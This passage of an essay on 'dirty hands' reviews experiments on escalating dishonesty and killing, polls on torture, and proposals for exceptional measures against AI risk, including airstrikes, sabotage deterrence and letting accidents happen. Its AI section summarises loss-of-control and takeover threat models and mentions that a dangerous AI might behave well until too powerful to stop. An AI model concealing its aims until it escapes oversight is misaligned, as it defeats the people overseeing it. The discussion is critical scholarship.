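The researchers also scanned the brains of 25 participants. As the rounds went on, the amygdala, a region that responds to emotional events, reacted less to lies of the same size. The more its response fell from one selfish lie to the next, the more the following lie grew. Tali Sharot, who led the research, told Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that the first time you cheat on your taxes you feel bad, and "that's good, it curbs your dishonesty". She said the feeling is weaker the next time, so it holds you back less. The neuroscientist Tom Johnstone called the idea intriguing but wanted to see it confirmed in a larger sample.

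Only self-serving lies grew, but the biggest lies were those that helped both people. They averaged about £13, compared with £7 for lies that helped the liar at the partner's expense. The finding may therefore apply to a leader with dirty hands, who is supposed to act for other people but can also benefit himself. If he finds the bomb, he saves thousands of people and probably his own career.

Later experiments suggest that whether lying escalates depends on how researchers pay participants. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, had 76 students throw a computerized die 20 times and write down the first result of each round, with higher numbers earning more. The students believed nobody could check. When the researchers paid them for one round picked at random, as Garrett's team had, lying rose steadily. When the researchers paid for every round, lying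 rose at first and then fell.

Wu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Effron and colleagues, who paid people for all 20 rounds. Participants lied less while many rounds remained and more in the last one. Lying declined slightly over time in the first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, which also paid people for every correct answer.

So repetition doesn't always make people worse. A leader's position is perhaps closer to the version in which only one round counts, since a single crisis can decide how people remember a whole career. But this is only an analogy, and *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* concludes from seven large experiments that effects in this field are probably smaller than reported. The experiments did suggest that people lie a little less after committing in writing to be honest, which slightly supports Walzer's hope that other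 people can uphold a rule by continuing to insist on it.

### The insect grinder

Killing is harder to study than lying. The psychologist Andy Martens and his colleagues built a machine from a coffee grinder and asked students to drop live pill bugs into it. Improbable Research's *Dr. Martens’ Extermination Machine* (2012) explains that a hidden stopper kept the insects away from the blades, while torn paper inside the grinder made a convincing noise.

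In the first experiments, published in 2007 and summarized in Blatter's *Does it Bug You?* (2017), researchers told some participants to kill more bugs than others as practice, then let everyone kill at their own pace for a fixed time. Those who had killed more in practice went on to kill more in the timed round, but only if they saw some similarity between themselves and insects.

Martens and his colleagues think that guilt caused the increase, because people who feel bad about killing want to believe it was all right, and killing again lets them act as though it was. This is a problem for anyone who relies on guilt as a restraint, since the participants whose killing increased were the ones who felt some kinship with their victims.

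Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, ran a simpler version in which 50 students had two 12-second turns. Jarrett (2012), in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*, reports that students who thought the killing was real put in 4.6 bugs on average in the first turn and 5.4 in the second. Students who knew that no bugs would die put in about 5.5 both times, so practice alone doesn't explain the increase.

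The researchers describe this as escalation, but the students who thought they were killing started more slowly than the others and then caught up. They may just have stopped hesitating, without developing any wish to kill more. That would still have worried Williams, who wanted politicians to keep their reluctance.

Martens took part in this repeat and in another in 2010, so independent researchers need to test the finding. Two psychologists at the University of Alberta have used the same task to study related questions. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, varied how human the insects seemed. Participants killed more of them and felt less guilt when the insects seemed less human, partly because they found the killing easier to justify as moral.

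Blatter asked some students to write about a value that mattered to them before they used the grinder to kill bugs. When students could choose how many bugs to kill, those who had written about a value felt less distress afterwards than those who hadn't. When Blatter set the number, those who had written felt more guilt than the others. Blatter didn't test whether students would kill again, but the results suggest that thinking about one's own good character can relieve guilt or increase it.

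*Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* reports two studies that used imaginary situations. People who had behaved unethically became more willing to do so again after thinking of moral arguments for it. The effect was stronger in people for whom being moral was a less important part of who they were, which partly supports Walzer's preference for good people in office. But Walzer's leader has an excellent argument for what he did, not a flimsy excuse, and he will remember it the next time officials ask him to approve torture.

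### Students and leaders

A student in one of these experiments decides alone within seconds, while a leader may have days and several advisers. Advisers can strengthen a leader's hesitation or remove it. Daschner's heads of department resisted his order, while the US Justice Department's lawyers reassured the CIA. Experiments on people acting alone can't show which is more common.

Leaders also rarely do the harm themselves. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment by Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues in which people who operated a fake killing machine from another room tried to kill more ladybirds than people in the same room as the insects. Telling people that the machine was in another state made no significant further difference. A minister who signs an order in her office may therefore feel as little as one on another continent, and guilt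 may affect her less than it affects students who operate a grinder themselves.

Garrett's participants could lie 60 times in one sitting, but a leader may face only one decision about torture in a whole career. Interrogators and the officials who prepare the requests are more likely to get used to it. A new leader's advisers may therefore have stopped feeling the guilt that she is supposed to feel.

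The most serious gap in these experiments is that nobody had a good reason to do wrong. The parents were late, the students wanted a few more pounds, and the insects posed no threat. Researchers could get closer to dirty hands by giving people a strong reason to break a promise, such as preventing a much larger loss to somebody else. They could then ask half of those who broke it to apologize and pay compensation, and a week later give everyone a much weaker reason to break another promise. If those who had apologized and paid broke the second promise more readily than those who hadn't, critics of penance would have direct evidence, which research on licensing and day-care fines can't provide.

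## Surveys and audience votes on leaders who do wrong to prevent disaster

Walzer thought "we" want leaders who have scruples and overcome them when they must, but he offered no evidence that other people agreed. Psychologists and pollsters have since asked tens of thousands of people about leaders who would harm some people to protect others, but have seldom asked about a leader who does so and feels guilty.

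### Approving the act and disliking the person

People can approve of an act and still think worse of whoever does it. In *When It Takes a Bad Person to Do the Right Thing* (2013), the psychologists Eric Luis Uhlmann, Luke Zhu and David Tannenbaum described a lifeboat that would sink unless somebody threw a dying man overboard. Participants thought throwing him overboard was right, but they had a low opinion of the motives and character of people who did it. In two further studies, a hospital administrator refused to fund an expensive operation to save a child and instead bought equipment the hospital needed. Participants praised the decision but thought the administrator lacked empathy.

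This resembles Walzer's view, except that Walzer's leader is a good man who becomes guilty by giving the order, while the participants seem to have thought the act revealed what the person had been like all along. Voters who reason like this might want a leader to order the torture and then vote against him for being willing to.

### Trust during the pandemic

Voters would have a practical reason to reject such a leader if they couldn't trust him with anything else. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 23,929 participants in 22 countries in late 2020. Each participant read about leaders who had taken sides in real disputes over COVID-19.

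Three of the disputes were about sacrificing some people's interests for the greater good. Leaders disagreed over whether to give ventilators to younger patients first, whether to consider reopening schools and businesses, and whether to make everyone carry a tracing device. The other two were about whether a country should keep its medicine and protective equipment for its own citizens or send them wherever they would do the most good. A strict utilitarian would accept the sacrifices and share the supplies.

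Participants rated how much they trusted a leader. They also chose between two leaders, one from each side of a dispute, to manage money that others had donated to the children's charity UNICEF. The chosen leader could keep some of the money.

| The leader's position | Average trust (1 to 7) | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice some people's interests for the greater good | 3.35 | 28% |
| Refuse to do so | 4.95 | 72% |
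| Send supplies where they do the most good | 4.51 | 60% |
| Keep supplies for the country's own citizens | 3.98 | 40% |

The pattern was the same in all 22 countries, though weaker in some, including Israel, South Korea and China. Some of the gap in votes reflected participants' backgrounds and their own opinions on the disputes. When the researchers adjusted for these in their main analysis, leaders who would share supplies got only half the votes, and those who would sacrifice people got 21%. A second planned analysis of the votes did not meet the team's strict threshold for a reliable result, although their extra analyses agreed with the main one.

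So people distrust leaders who would use utilitarian reasoning to justify harming some people for the sake of others, but they don't seem to object to such reasoning in general. However, the vote measured whom people trusted with a charity's money, not whom they would want in office during a bombing campaign. Everett and colleagues cite earlier research in which utilitarians seemed less trustworthy but more competent.

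The study also left out Walzer's kind of leader, who would impose the tracing devices and admit that he was wronging people. The leader who favoured compulsory tracing said that "sometimes you have to sacrifice the right to privacy for the greater good" and expressed no regret. His opponent refused to sacrifice privacy at all. Participants therefore chose between something like a consequentialist and something like an absolutist.

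### Whether hesitation helps

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, came closer to testing scruples. They told 119 people about two men who had each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided after long thought. Participants thought Nate had the better character when both men kept the money, but preferred Justin when both handed the wallet in.

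The second experiment used a much nastier case, with 553 students. Pamela is struggling to support two children. Her rich employer, whose interest in her son worries her, offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. Students who read that she accepted judged her less harshly if she had taken three days to decide rather than three seconds. They assumed that a slow decision meant she was less certain and cared more about protecting her children. The Jury Expert said in a summary for lawyers that a person who hesitates before doing something dishonest shows that she "has good inside of her as well".

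This suggests that Walzer's leader would do better to agonize, at least among people who think the torture was wrong. People who think it was right might prefer a leader who gave the order at once, just as participants preferred Justin when he quickly returned the wallet. But in Pamela's case, the penalty for doing the right thing slowly was small enough to be due to chance, so a hesitant leader would probably gain more than he lost with a divided public. This is a guess, because keeping the wallet and giving up the boy were plainly wrong and prevented no disaster.

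Guilt may help in the same way. Critcher and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people gave less praise to someone who looked unhappy about helping, and less blame to someone who looked unhappy about doing harm. People might therefore blame a visibly distressed leader less. But they can do so without trusting him more, and these studies don't show whether an apology for a justified wrong would restore the trust that Everett's leaders lost.

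If hesitation earns leaders lenience, they also have a reason to pretend to hesitate. A minister who decided in three seconds could wait three days to announce her decision and then look exhausted. Voters can't see how long she really hesitated. If there were a bomb in the city, the delay could kill people.

### The pilot's trial

Theatre audiences have given the largest collection of verdicts on a wrong done to prevent a disaster. In *Terror*, a 2015 play by the German lawyer Ferdinand von Schirach, terrorists hijack an airliner with 164 people on board and steer it towards a stadium holding 70,000. An air force major, Lars Koch, shoots it down against orders. He goes on trial for murder, and the audience votes on the verdict.

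Most audiences acquit him. Lyric Hammersmith, a London theatre then staging the play, reported in *Guilty. Not Guilty. What’s already been decided…* that 61% of 330,861 theatregoers worldwide had voted not guilty by the summer of 2017. Schulze Zurmussen (2026), in *Ferdinand von Schirach*, gives a later total of 603,129 theatregoers at 123 theatres in 32 countries, and reports that more than 60% of those in Germany have voted to acquit. Every British performance up to June 23, 2017 had ended in acquittal, but the vote that night was close, according to the blog Partially Obstructed View (2017). Everything Theatre (2017) reported a vote of 196 to 104 on another night. Von Schirach told The Theatre Times that the split was almost always 60 to 40 and he was surprised so many people had agreed with the prosecutor.

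Television viewers were much more lenient. According to INPUT Archive, the German broadcaster ARD showed a film version, *Terror*, on October 17, 2016, and let viewers vote online, by telephone or by text message. Schulze Zurmussen reports that almost 90% voted to acquit. Stations in Austria and Switzerland showed the film the same evening, and about 87% of Austrian voters and 84% of Swiss voters acquitted Koch.

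The theatregoers of 2017 had chosen to buy tickets for a courtroom drama, so they weren't a random sample of the public, and a bigger audience doesn't correct for that. A random sample of the same size would have made the 61% accurate to within about a fifth of a percentage point. In a country split evenly over Koch, 60% of votes would be for acquittal if people who favoured it were one and a half times as likely to vote as people who opposed it. To produce 87%, they would have to be nearly seven times as likely. That difference seems too large to explain the television vote by itself, so most viewers probably did want to acquit him. But theatres and television gave such different results that neither figure should be read as a country's opinion. Theatregoers had also gone out to hear both sides, while viewers could vote by phone without paying much attention.

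The meaning of an acquittal is also unclear. The judge in the play tells the audience that they can't find Koch guilty and then have him pardoned. This rules out the verdict closest to Walzer's view, which resembles the Frankfurt court's decision to convict Daschner and suspend his fine. Someone who thinks that Koch did what he had to do and is guilty of a terrible wrong can express only one of those beliefs by voting. Others might vote not guilty because they think Koch acted wrongly but under unbearable pressure.

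Schulze Zurmussen criticizes the play for blurring these differences. It never explains how a justification differs from an excuse in criminal law, though she thinks a German court would probably have spent much longer on whether Koch could be excused. It also doesn't show him struggling with his conscience. He knows that Germany's constitutional court has ruled out shooting down such a plane, and he calmly defends his decision by comparing the numbers of lives. Because Koch displays no scruples, the votes can't show whether people want leaders to have them.

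He also knew that the passengers were trying to get into the cockpit, but he couldn't see whether they were about to succeed. A passenger's widow asks about this in court, but neither verdict addresses it. A real minister would have to decide with the same doubt, which the play makes it easy for voters to forget.

### Asking about torture

Opinion polls can avoid the problem of self-selected audiences, but their results depend on the questions. In July 2004, a few months after photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq came out, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information could be justified. Fifteen percent answered "often", 28% "sometimes", 21% "rarely" and 32% "never". Because the "rarely" answers can be grouped with either side, a supporter of torture could say that 64% thought it could be justified, while an opponent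 could say that 53% thought it was rarely or never justified. Walzer, who thought torture was always wrong and very occasionally necessary, might have struggled to choose between "rarely" and "never".

*U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009* (Gronke, Rejali and colleagues, 2010), the best-known review of American polls on the subject, concludes that most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even when pollsters described an imminent attack or said that torture would work. A majority in favour appeared only after Obama took office. This is good evidence against the common belief that most people support torture in a ticking-bomb case, though the number of opponents depends partly on how one counts people who said torture was "rarely" justified.

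The word "torture" probably affects people's answers too. In December 2014, after the Senate report on the CIA's secret prisons, Pew asked whether the agency's "interrogation methods" had been justified. Fifty-one percent said yes and 29% said no. In January 2017, Pew asked whether torture was acceptable under any circumstances, and 48% said yes and 49% said no. The later question should have been easier to agree with, since it allowed for any emergency people could imagine, yet far more people said no. The polls were two years apart, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

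A survey for Amnesty International's *Attitudes to Torture* (2014) is the closest thing to a poll on dirty hands. Pollsters read statements to more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. Eighty-two percent agreed that clear rules against torture are crucial because any use of it is immoral. Thirty-six percent agreed that torture is sometimes necessary and acceptable to gain information that may protect the public. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% agreed with both statements.

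Some of those people surely said yes only because respondents tend to agree with what a pollster reads out, but others may have meant exactly what Walzer meant. Either way, many people who aren't philosophers will accept both halves of his paradox within a few minutes of each other.

### What a majority can authorize

While campaigning for president in 2016, Donald Trump promised to bring back waterboarding and much worse methods. His win would not have supported a claim that voters had authorized torture. Pew's even split came two months after the election, and people had voted for him because of taxes, immigration, judges and dislike of his opponent. An election can't separate these reasons, so the result wouldn't show what voters thought of torture even if it had been a major campaign issue, as Gross would require.

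Pollsters ask about the act directly, but they usually describe it with a certainty that officials never have. In the earlier example of 1,000 alarms, only about 16% of the requests that leaders approved involved a real bomb. People who approve of torturing a man who knows where the bomb is haven't approved of torturing six men to find one who does. If pollsters asked about the six men, the answers would be more useful to a minister than the votes on Koch.

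Officials can still use approval to estimate how likely a jury is to convict them or a legislature to protect them, and whether a rule still has public support. When the directors of Theater Vorpommern, in northern Germany, saw that 59.4% of audiences were acquitting Koch, they took it as a warning. They held discussions after performances to defend the constitution and explain what was wrong with Koch's reasoning, according to Theater Vorpommern (2016).

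Officials can learn more from public disapproval than from approval. Leaders with dirty hands claim to act for other people, which is hard to maintain if most of those people say beforehand that they don't want the act done. Approval does less to support the claim, because the passengers on the plane also had a right to be left alone, and the theatre audience can't waive it for them. Approval also doesn't amount to acquittal, since the people in Amnesty's survey who called torture both immoral and sometimes acceptable might let a leader order it, but they haven't said he would be innocent.

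## Exceptional measures against AI risk: proposals and government action

Some people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have proposed measures that would be plainly wrong in ordinary times, such as bombing data centres or letting avoidable accidents happen as a warning. In 2026 the US government began to restrict the most powerful AI models. None of the people behind these proposals and policies appeals to Walzer or to dirty hands, and they do not make the comparisons drawn here with his leader, Gross's model and earlier emergencies.

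### Whether there is an emergency

The main fear is superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how it might arrive too fast for anyone to control. Suppose a company builds an AI that does research as well as the best scientists and 100 times as fast, then runs 10,000 copies that design their successors. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. Nobody could rehearse the later stages safely, and today's safeguards are unreliable, so Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control. They also worry that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, and that one government could use it to dominate the others.

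VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. They add that some want to stop training new models entirely.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. For example, a new drug needs clinical trials however quickly AI discovers it. They see a growing gap between AI's results on problems with checkable answers and on open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. Since they expect capable models to remain widely available, they want governments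 to reform institutions and make society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

Walzer allowed terrible acts only when a country had no other means of resisting the danger. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, there are other means, such as resilience, and destroying one data centre would achieve little while similar models ran elsewhere. But resilience may come too late if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how quickly the danger could develop. Past disasters can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

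The danger may also be hard to see in any single decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle, under which governments should avoid policies with a real chance of very serious harm. Suppose each of 50 new models adds a 0.1% chance of disaster. A regulator who considers one model at a time will approve them all, though together they carry a risk of nearly 5%. Vredenburgh points out that the principle doesn't specify whether to assess the models individually or together.

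Exceptional measures against AI risk can add up. Each new search power or secret order may seem small compared with the end of the world, so officials who judge them one at a time could approve 50 of them.

### Force between governments

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest AI models, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later stressed that he meant force used by governments to enforce a public agreement. He rejected violence by private individuals and thought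 it would also fail to stop AI.

This distinction matters because a government that knows the rules in advance can avoid an attack by following them. But the technicians and cleaners in the building may have had no say in what their government did. The article doesn't discuss what anyone would owe their families.

If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence would kill everyone, the danger is graver than anything Britain faced in 1940. It is much harder to know how much an airstrike would reduce that danger. If a strike carried a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people, the expected toll would be ten million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the strike would have to reduce the chance of extinction by an eighth of a percentage point to save as many lives as it was expected to take, and nobody can measure so small a change.

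Yudkowsky's institute has since drafted treaties that turn his demand into detailed rules. In a 2025 draft, Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computing power used to train AI, track AI chips, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. They could act against violators, but their measures should be proportionate and limit harm to civilians. The research ban would also harm scientists who had done nothing wrong and whose work had been legal the year before. A treaty could include money to retrain them, which would cost little compared with enforcing the treaty.

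Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would keep a voluntary ban, since armies want the abilities it would forbid. They expect governments to deter one another instead. Any country that tried to build a superintelligence first could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, covertly if possible and by open attack in the extreme case. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

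One proposal for protecting bystanders is to build data centres far from cities and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. These precautions would help, but they don't cover what happens to people who are harmed anyway. If sabotage shut down the computers that a hospital relied on, its patients might never learn which government was responsible, and so couldn't ask it for compensation.

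The proposal is closer to political realism than to dirty hands. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly describe what governments will do to survive, and say little about whether doing it would wrong anyone. They say the standoff shouldn't last for decades as nuclear deterrence has, but they set no date for its end.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more general danger, that somebody will invent an easy way for small groups to destroy cities. He argued that civilization might then survive only with stronger global government and preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop them before they act. To show what this might involve, he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. He acknowledged that such a system could help a tyrant, and presented it as something a vulnerable world might need rather than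 as a plan.

Even an extremely accurate system would stop many innocent people. If it raised one false alarm a day for every million people, the police would wrongly stop 8,000 people a day, or nearly three million a year. Bostrom is more concerned with the risk of despotism than with remedies for individuals. But people stopped by mistake would need a record of what happened and somebody outside the police to complain to.

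### Waiting for an accident

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that ordinary safety work might make extinction more likely. People probably won't support a ban on advanced AI until they have seen it do serious harm, and safety work prevents the smaller accidents that might persuade them. It might therefore be better to let those accidents happen and use them to win support.

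Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that this is permissible. The harm would be fairly likely, while the ban might never come and might turn out to be unnecessary. They also doubt that it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they had fixed, and a very large one might leave nobody able to respond. There might also be no warning at all, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

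Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who expects AI to destroy humanity but lacks the political support for a ban. He enforces the safety rules loosely, hoping for an accident that will change people's minds. She thinks he may be using the victims as a mere means, because his plan depends on their suffering. A regulator who relaxed the same rules to help the economy would not intend the accident, though he might cause as many deaths. He would also have less reason to expect an accident of the right size.

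Simply counting lives favours the first regulator. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the accident is the right size, a 20% chance that it then leads to a lasting ban, and a 10% chance that the ban prevents extinction. The whole plan then has only a 0.6% chance of working, but 0.6% of eight billion people is 48 million, so an accident that killed 10,000 people would seem justified. As with an immeasurable disaster, this reasoning would justify almost any crime.

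Sterri and Skjelbred would use unemployment instead. If AI replaced many workers quickly, labour movements around the world might demand a ban. Their plan might mean speeding up automation for a time and opposing measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income, because workers "need to feel the pain". They admit that it is "ethically dubious" but think it better than using accidents. People generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines, partly because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run.

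That is a good defence of a firm that automates to cut costs. It is less convincing as a defence of people who want automation to hurt workers so that the workers will rebel. They would be using the workers much as the regulator uses the accident victims, though the harm to the workers would be smaller.

Both plans would also be hard to admit. Sterri and Skjelbred note that activists who had done nothing to prevent automation would have trouble organizing its victims. Some activists would therefore have to speed up automation while others led the protests, and Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the public finding out. Gross thought public disclosure would restrain officials, but here it would ruin the plan, so the people harmed would probably never get an apology or learn that anyone owed them one.

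### Arguments for restraint from people who accept the danger

Years before his article in *Time*, Yudkowsky argued against breaking moral rules for the greater good. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* and *Ethical Injunctions*, both from 2008, he argued that evolution has made people seek power while sincerely believing that they will use it for others. When people conclude that they should break a serious rule for everyone's benefit, this bias is often a more likely explanation than a real exception to the rule. He therefore recommended keeping certain rules even when breaking them seems best.

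He applied this to invented cases too. He accepted that killing one person to save five might be right if the facts were exactly as described, but he denied that a human being could ever be that sure of them.

Yudkowsky would want Walzer's leader to distrust his own judgement that the stakes are high enough. This is close to Hall's advice about claims of necessity, but Yudkowsky bases it on human psychology rather than the record of governments.

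It is harder to reconcile with his later call for airstrikes, since presidents and generals have the same biased brains as everyone else. His best reply is that a treaty needs the agreement of many governments, which can check one another's reasoning in public. This is much safer than a decision by one person or a secret group. But if one frightening argument persuaded them all, the governments could all be making the same mistake.

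Separate groups acting on their own judgement create another problem, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose 20 groups consider the same drastic act, which would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will act. The outcome depends on the most mistaken group, even though the typical group is right. Each group therefore has a reason to hold back if the others know the same facts and have held back.

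People can also respond badly to an emergency in less violent ways. Anna Salamon, an AI safety researcher, wrote *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) after meeting people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because of AI. She saw some justification for calling AI risk an emergency. Her first principle, according to the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), is that the time-scale matters. A parent can go without sleep for a night to get a child to hospital, but nobody can go without sleep for ten years. A government can likewise manage without normal procedures for a week, but over ten years it will make many mistakes that those procedures would have caught.

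### The American government in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models for up to 30 days before release. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order laid the groundwork for workable regulation but should have made it mandatory. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) was more worried that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and judicial accountability.

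On June 12 the Commerce Department used its discretion to impose export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, on Anthropic. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, describes the directive as a halt to foreign use of two models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. Hendrix saw the episode as further evidence that the country needed more stable regulation.

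The order was mild compared with the proposals to use force, since nobody was injured or locked up. It relied on powers that Congress had already granted, so it was not extra-legal. But a small software company that depended on one of the models and lost $2,000 a day would have lost $38,000 by July 1 through no fault of its own. American courts might well apply the reasoning of the *Caltex* case and leave the company to bear the loss. The German rule on special sacrifice might not help it either, because so many other customers were in the same position.

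The order also shows how weak the checks on legalized powers can be. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the law under which judges normally review government agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. A law like Canada's would have required the government to set up an inquiry by August 30.

The testing framework is even harder to judge, because the government hasn't published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who can see it, or whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

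Officials may have good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a description of what a model can do might help criminals. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know which models the framework covers or who makes the decisions. Without this information, a company can't show that an official went beyond the rules, and voters can't approve or reject the rules.

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Less than four months earlier, the government had forced one of the six companies to withdraw its models.

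### Proposals to put the powers in law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to replace such improvised measures with a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. VandeHei and Allen report that he suggests companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by six weeks.

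Such a wait probably wouldn't give anyone dirty hands. Governments make companies wait before selling new drugs, and nobody thinks this wrongs the companies. Patients may still lose out from a delay in training AI models. If discoveries made with the next model would save 100,000 lives a year, a 75-day delay could lead to about 20,000 deaths. Nobody could identify these people, and they have no right to have a company train a model by a particular date. The delay might therefore call for regret but not compensation, though a government should still consider these deaths when it decides how long the wait should be.

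David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out smaller competitors. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of a $20 billion company's revenue but all the revenue of a $20 million company. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them. Congress could exempt small companies whose models lack dangerous abilities, or pay for their tests. Sacks is right to look at who gains from a claim of necessity, but suspicion alone doesn't show that the danger isn't real.

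Some Democrats want to go much further. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes their draft Ban Superintelligence Act, which would require permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could be barred from the industry for ten. The head of the department would decide which AI counted as "advanced" and could change the definition over time. A flexible definition makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but the same person would then write and enforce a rule that could send people to prison. Congress could keep the flexibility by voting on each change.

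China has a general emergency system with phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the authorities were extending it to advanced AI but were still developing the measures for prevention and warning. This plan includes recovery, whereas in the American proposals officials would do most of their work before anything went wrong.

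### Anthropic's apology

Amodei still opposes a general pause. He thinks that stopping is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI's benefits are great. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His argument resembles that of a leader with dirty hands, who reasons that the work is dangerous but that somebody worse would do it if he didn't.

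Like the American leaders who chose between invading Japan and dropping the bomb, Anthropic helped create the situation it uses to justify its actions. Amodei admits that a company at the front of the field also speeds the field up. He thinks Anthropic has still reduced the danger by giving other companies reasons to copy its safety practices, though he concedes it has "made many mistakes". Outsiders would find it hard to check whether Anthropic has reduced the danger, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it. They could more easily check his promise to stop if the independent evaluators were free to publish their findings.

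Anthropic came closer to a moral confession in January 2026, when it published a constitution describing the character and values it tries to give its AI model, Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It admits that competition, lack of time and immature science affect how it treats Claude, and that this could seriously harm Claude. It adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." Elsewhere it apologizes to any of its models that its mistakes have already "harmed or wronged".

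The apology by itself is not a claim to dirty hands. Somebody who apologizes for a mistake thinks they should have acted differently, whereas Walzer's leader would give the same order again. The passage about non-ideal conditions is closer to such a claim. In it, Anthropic says it is betting that taking part in AI development is better than leaving it to others, and it refuses to use the circumstances as an excuse. It would have made almost exactly Walzer's claim if it had added that going ahead was right but still wronged somebody.

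Nobody knows whether AI models can be wronged, so it is uncertain whether there is anyone to apologize to. Anthropic acknowledges this, which is why its apology is conditional. It has also promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it has released, and to interview models before retiring them. These modest forms of repair would make sense if the models matter morally, and they require few resources.

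Anthropic trains Claude on the document in which it apologizes to Claude, so Claude's acceptance of the apology would be poor evidence of forgiveness. Similarly, Governor Eyre's assent to his own indemnity was poor evidence that Jamaicans had forgiven him. The people whom AI might harm could give better evidence of forgiveness, since Anthropic doesn't train them. But the apology isn't addressed to them, even though the company believes its industry could endanger them all.

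### The proposals and actions compared

The table applies five tests drawn from the earlier emergencies. "Repair" means anything offered to the people harmed, not counting efforts to harm fewer of them.

| Case | Open admission | Named victims | Body that can refuse approval | Repair | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's enforced ban | Open about the use of force | None | Governments that would have to sign | None in the 2023 article | None; the ban is indefinite |
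| Sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it | The threat is public, but covert acts would be secret | None | None; each government decides alone | None set out | Not meant to last for decades, but no date |
| Using accidents as warnings | Would defeat the plan | None | None | None | None |
| Order against Anthropic, June 2026 | The public soon knew of it, but officials admitted no wrong | Anthropic, though not its customers | Courts, with very limited powers | None reported | Ended after 19 days |
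| Government testing framework | Text not published | None | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amodei's proposed law | Argued in public, with a general admission of mistakes | None | Congress | Not among its five principles | 60 to 90 days for each wait; none for the law |
| Anthropic's constitution | Admits non-ideal conditions and apologizes conditionally | Its own models | None | Keeps and interviews retired models | None |

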